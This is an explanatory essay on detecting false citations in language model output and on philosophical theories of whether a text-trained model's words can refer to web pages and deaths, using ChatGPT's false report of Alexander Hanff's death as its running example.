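When a system supplies the documents, the model only has to cite the right one, so whether the reference exists is not in question. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *FACTUM*, using two Llama models that wrote reports from up to 15 documents and cited them by number. A larger Llama model labelled a citation false if the document did not support the claim, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human assessors.

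The researchers examined the activations at the number in each citation. At every layer, they separated what attention added, a, from what the feed-forward network added, f. Two of their four measures were

force = ‖f‖  and  alignment = (a·f) / (‖a‖ ‖f‖)

Force is the size of the feed-forward contribution, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model is recalling stored knowledge. Alignment is 1 if the two contributions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other two measures are how closely the citation matches the documents the model is attending to, and how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which the researchers think helps the model combine information.

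Correct citations had greater force in both models, so recalled knowledge seems to have helped the models cite correctly. Correct citations also had higher alignment in the smaller model, but lower alignment in the most accurate detector for the larger model. That detector had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.670 for a simple measure of how improbable the text was under the model and 0.481 for the model's own estimate of whether the citation was correct.

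The signal is modest, and it cannot reflect a source's non-existence, because every document the models cited was real and in the prompt. Activations can therefore help predict a false citation without containing information about whether the source exists.

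## Whether a text-trained model's words can refer to pages and deaths

Even if a probe could reliably distinguish real pages and deaths from invented ones, the model's words and internal states might merely correlate with the real ones without being about them. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it stands for reference. When ChatGPT wrote that Alexander Hanff had died in 2019, it made a false claim about Hanff only if the name in its output referred to him.

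Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on text can use words to refer to things like pages and deaths. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The main theories can be compared on three examples: the word "obituary", the address of a real Guardian article, and the address ChatGPT invented for Hanff's obituary.

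### Why form might not be enough

The best-known argument against comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things speakers intend to communicate, and each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent it can be used to convey. To understand e is to recover i. Intents concern something outside language, such as the window that a speaker wants someone to open. A model that learns only by predicting strings receives e but never i, so its training contains too little information to work out which pairs belong to M. More text would not help, because it would contain only more expressions.

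They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict one islander's replies to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not pick one out from a set of objects. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", and the reply makes sense only because she interprets it. On this view, Hanff supplied the meaning in the same way when he read ChatGPT's output as a report of his death.

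Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without the programs' inputs and outputs, could not learn what running a program does. Links resemble this example because a web address is a kind of instruction, and training text seldom pairs it with the page it leads to. Bender and Koller accept that some code comes with tests that list inputs and expected outputs, which would give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. Training a model on documents preceded by their addresses might provide something similar for links.

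The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, and it is unclear how far it extends to chatbots fine-tuned on human ratings. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be exposed when it had to reason about real objects. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. These answers are evidence against the prediction, but not against the definition of meaning behind it.

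### Meaning from relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", although the first has no discernible referent and the second does not exist. They can reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, a park in the city. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its role among other concepts, and that reference is an optional part of that role.

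"Obituary" fits this account well because an obituary can be a newspaper column, a web page or a radio broadcast, as long as it reports a death and looks back on a life. A model would have much of the word's meaning if its states for obituaries, deaths and funerals were related in the right way. Piantadosi and Hill note that a symbol means "and" only if it combines correctly with the symbols for true and false. By the same standard, a state means "dead" only if it has the right effects on other states, such as ruling the person out as next month's speaker. Models that could find out about a death but still recommended the person for future work did not meet this standard.

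Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers can't determine what a model means from its training data or design alone, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. The interpretability experiments on deaths and links are therefore directly relevant to their theory.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that any number of networks of concepts could be coherent, and that relations within a network do not determine which network fits the actual world. The problem is clearest with names. A model could correctly connect Hanff's supposed death with a funeral and an obituary, but those connections would not settle whether the claim was about him or about another man who fitted the same description.

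### The history of a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, base their answer on where names come from. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

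Luke can refer to Peano by name even though he has never met him and his only substantive belief about him is false, so reference requires neither experience nor accurate beliefs. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The strings in a model's training data have the same history, even if the model has no access to it. If the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, which they leave open, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

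If a name's history of use can fix what a model's words refer to, then ChatGPT's statement about Hanff referred to him, because the use of his name in its training text goes back to him, and the statement was false. "Obituary" would refer in much the same way. Ordinary speakers can also rely on experts to fix a word's reference, as people do when they talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart.

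One objection is that a speaker must intend to refer. Luke can refer to Peano without intending to speak of someone he can correctly describe, since his description fits Gödel. But he may still need an implicit intention to use the name as others do, which even a small child can have. Mandelkern and Linzen do not settle whether a model can have such an intention. They compare the model with Izzy, an imaginary person isolated from birth who learns language only through a text screen, and expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human who asks to be let out, so he plainly has the kind of intentions that are in doubt for a model.

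This theory also implies that a probe of a model's activations can't, on its own, show what the model's words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen use Putnam's example of a planet where a different substance looks and behaves like water. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people there may have the same beliefs about "water" as people on Earth but refer to something else. Similarly, two models with identical activations could use the name "Alexander Hanff" to refer to different men if their training texts were about different men.

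### New sentences and new names

A model may not need to belong to a community for its words to refer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the view that models are a technology for passing on human writing, like a printing press. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the word on an accidental photocopy. They call the biographer's reference basic and the photocopy's derivative.

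Models also write sentences that are not copies. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from human text. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence, but only the individual words would have meaning. Language models are closer to the first program, because they reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. ChatGPT's report of Hanff's death could therefore be a meaningful claim about him even if ChatGPT had no beliefs.

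Lederman and Mahowald then describe a harder case, in which they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had a role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before.

Human intentions might still explain this, whether those of the people who rated the model's answers, its developers, the prompt's writer or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with all four. For example, if the same prompt were generated at random, there would be no intention behind it, but the name in the reply would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They consider the reader's intentions the most promising explanation, but a reader can also make sense of marks the wind leaves in sand.

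A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism is a theory of mind on which a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so under that theory this would be evidence that the model had such an intention. Lederman and Mahowald claim no more than that, and they say much more work is needed to establish how reliably models can do such tasks.

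### What gives an internal state its content

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a model's internal states, as well as its words, refer to things. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding. A representation may be connected to a thing in the world, to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what speakers in a conversation both understand, or to a database. Only the connection to the world counts as reference, because the other four connect representations to other representations.

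Under their theory, a state must meet two conditions to represent a thing. First, it must carry information about the thing. That information can arrive indirectly, since most people can think about enriched uranium although they know of it only from others. Second, a process such as evolution or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Without a function, error would be impossible. A brain cell whose function is to detect edges makes an error if it fires when there is no edge, but smoke without a fire is not an error, because smoke does not have the function of indicating fire.

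Predicting the next token gives a model's states a function that concerns only text, but fine-tuning for truthful answers can give them one that depends on the world. In a summary of the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the second condition as a history of selection, in which training preserves a state because the information it carries helps the model succeed. They add that predicting text might be enough on its own in narrow domains such as board games.

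If raters penalise false reports of deaths but nobody opens the links a chatbot gives, training may favour states that track who is dead, but it does not favour states that track which pages exist. The chatbot could then have states that refer to deaths but none that refer to pages, even though pages consist largely of text.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this kind of fine-tuning also produce text that seems meaningful. In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary feedback controller, whose states are also chosen because they guide successful behaviour. If the theory implies that the controller's states have content too, its standard for content may be too low. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection to the world is the relevant kind of grounding but says the problem is still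 unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have content that does not match human concepts. A state that researchers label "dead" might track people whom others describe in the past tense, including some who have retired but are still alive.

### The three examples compared

None of these theories was developed for web addresses. The table shows what each seems to imply for the three examples.

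| Theory | The word "obituary" | A real Guardian address | The invented address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent (Bender and Koller) | Has meaning for readers but not for the model | The same | The same, though the reader finds no page |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Has meaning if the model relates it properly to death | Has meaning if the model relates it properly to a page | Can have meaning without a referent |
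| History of use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Refers if the model belongs to the community | Refers if the model also got it from people who used it for the page | Does not refer, as no page was ever given this address |
| Derivative reference (Lederman and Mahowald) | Refers, as a copied word does | Refers if copied | Has meaningful parts but no referent as a whole |
| Function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Refers if training gave a state the function of tracking obituaries | Refers if training gave a state the function of tracking the page | Is a misrepresentation only if the model has the function of giving real addresses |

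On some theories of reference, the part of the invented address that names The Guardian's website can refer to that site, even though the whole address leads to no page. Similarly, "Hanff" and "The Guardian" have referents, although the full phrase "Hanff's obituary in The Guardian" does not.

Addresses also differ from names in how they connect to things. If ants traced a working address in the sand, anyone who typed it into a browser would get the page, because the site's server makes the connection. Lederman and Mahowald mention a precise thermometer that displays a temperature nobody has thought about. The reading seems to refer to that temperature because the thermometer's makers intended any number it displayed to count as a temperature. Similarly, a website's rules determine which page, if any, belongs to each address. So a model that guesses an address correctly has produced a string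 that leads to a page, but this is not evidence that any of the model's internal states refers to that page.

### Training on a page and reading about a death

A page can be part of a model's training data in a way that a death cannot. If the data include a Guardian obituary, the model has been trained on much of the obituary itself, but only on reports of the death.

This weakens the octopus argument for some words. The octopus cannot pick out a coconut because coconuts are not in the telegraph messages, but obituaries can be. Someone can give a text-only model an obituary, a recipe and a wedding announcement and ask which is the obituary. The model can apply the word to the thing it stands for, at least as far as the text shows what that thing is. It cannot tell a genuine obituary from a perfect forgery this way, because the difference is whether someone died.

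A model trained on a page may not be able to refer to it by its address, because preparing training text usually separates the two. Piantadosi and Hill mention Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, which people once thought were different objects but are both Venus. Similarly, a model may have learned the text of an obituary, and its address from a reference list, without connecting them.

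A search tool can make the missing connection between a chatbot's words and a web page. When the chatbot opens a link, it no longer has to rely on what others wrote about the page, although the site may block the tool or send it something different from what a reader sees.

When the model looks up a death, the tool finds another report, which may be newer and more reliable than the training text but is the same kind of evidence. This does not stop the model from referring to the death, since most people also learn of deaths from reports. Hanff, however, did not need a source to know that he was alive, and the model could not get comparable evidence from anything it opened.

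Search may therefore change the case for links more than for deaths, but it is not clear that the model itself gains the ability to refer to pages. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model attached to a robot does not gain new powers of reference merely because another part of the system moves around. Attaching a browser to a finished model might likewise leave the model's own states unchanged. The case for reference to pages would be stronger if developers trained the model with the browser and rewarded it for answers that depended on opening the right page, because training could then select states that track pages.

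The experiment in which models replaced links that a checking program had flagged falls somewhere in between, since it changed the models' instructions and tools but not their training. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a task set in a prompt can give a model a temporary function that depends on the world. If so, a broken address could count as a misrepresentation during the experiment even if it would not in an ordinary chat. They leave open whether the content in such systems belongs to the model, the tool or the whole arrangement.

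### Criteria for a belief about a death or a page

Luke's case shows that a word can refer to something even when the person using it has no accurate beliefs about that thing. Whether a model believes that Hanff is dead is therefore a separate question from whether its words refer. Herrmann and Levinstein set the problem of reference aside when they propose their criteria for belief.

They explain why researchers cannot measure a model's beliefs as they would a person's. One method, the Brier score, has someone announce a probability x that a claim is true. They receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real degree of belief is p, they expect to receive

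p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

which is highest when x = p, so honesty pays best. This does not work for a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can inspect and change a model's activations far more precisely than they can a person's brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and helps determine the output. A state can meet their four criteria to varying degrees. The table gives possible tests for deaths and pages, assuming researchers have a probe that reads a probability of truth from the model's activations.

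| Criterion | Test for deaths | Test for pages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the probe give high values to "X is dead" for dead people and low values for living ones? | Does it separate real addresses from invented ones in the same style? |
| Coherence | Do the values for "X is dead" and "X is alive" add up to 1? | Is "this page exists and is an obituary" never rated more likely than "this page exists"? |
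| Uniformity | Does the same probe work for claims about births, jobs and cities? | Does a probe trained on claims about people also work for claims about pages? |
| Use | If researchers change the state from true to false, does the model stop writing about the person as dead? | If they change it from true to false, does the model stop citing the page and describing its contents? |

To assess accuracy, researchers would again need a comparison with static word embeddings. Coherence is a stricter test, because the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should sum to 1. If a probe gives 0.8 to "Hanff is dead" and 0.7 to "Hanff is alive", the total of 1.5 suggests that it is detecting something other than belief, perhaps how familiar his name is, even though the 0.8 alone looks like a confident belief.

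The uniformity criterion distinguishes a general record of what is true from a collection of separate cues. Probes trained to find errors in particular fields of a citation transfer poorly to other fields. This is a reason for caution, although the probes were not trained to detect truth in general. A model might also have reliable but separate states for deaths and for pages, which could help detect errors but would not meet the criterion.
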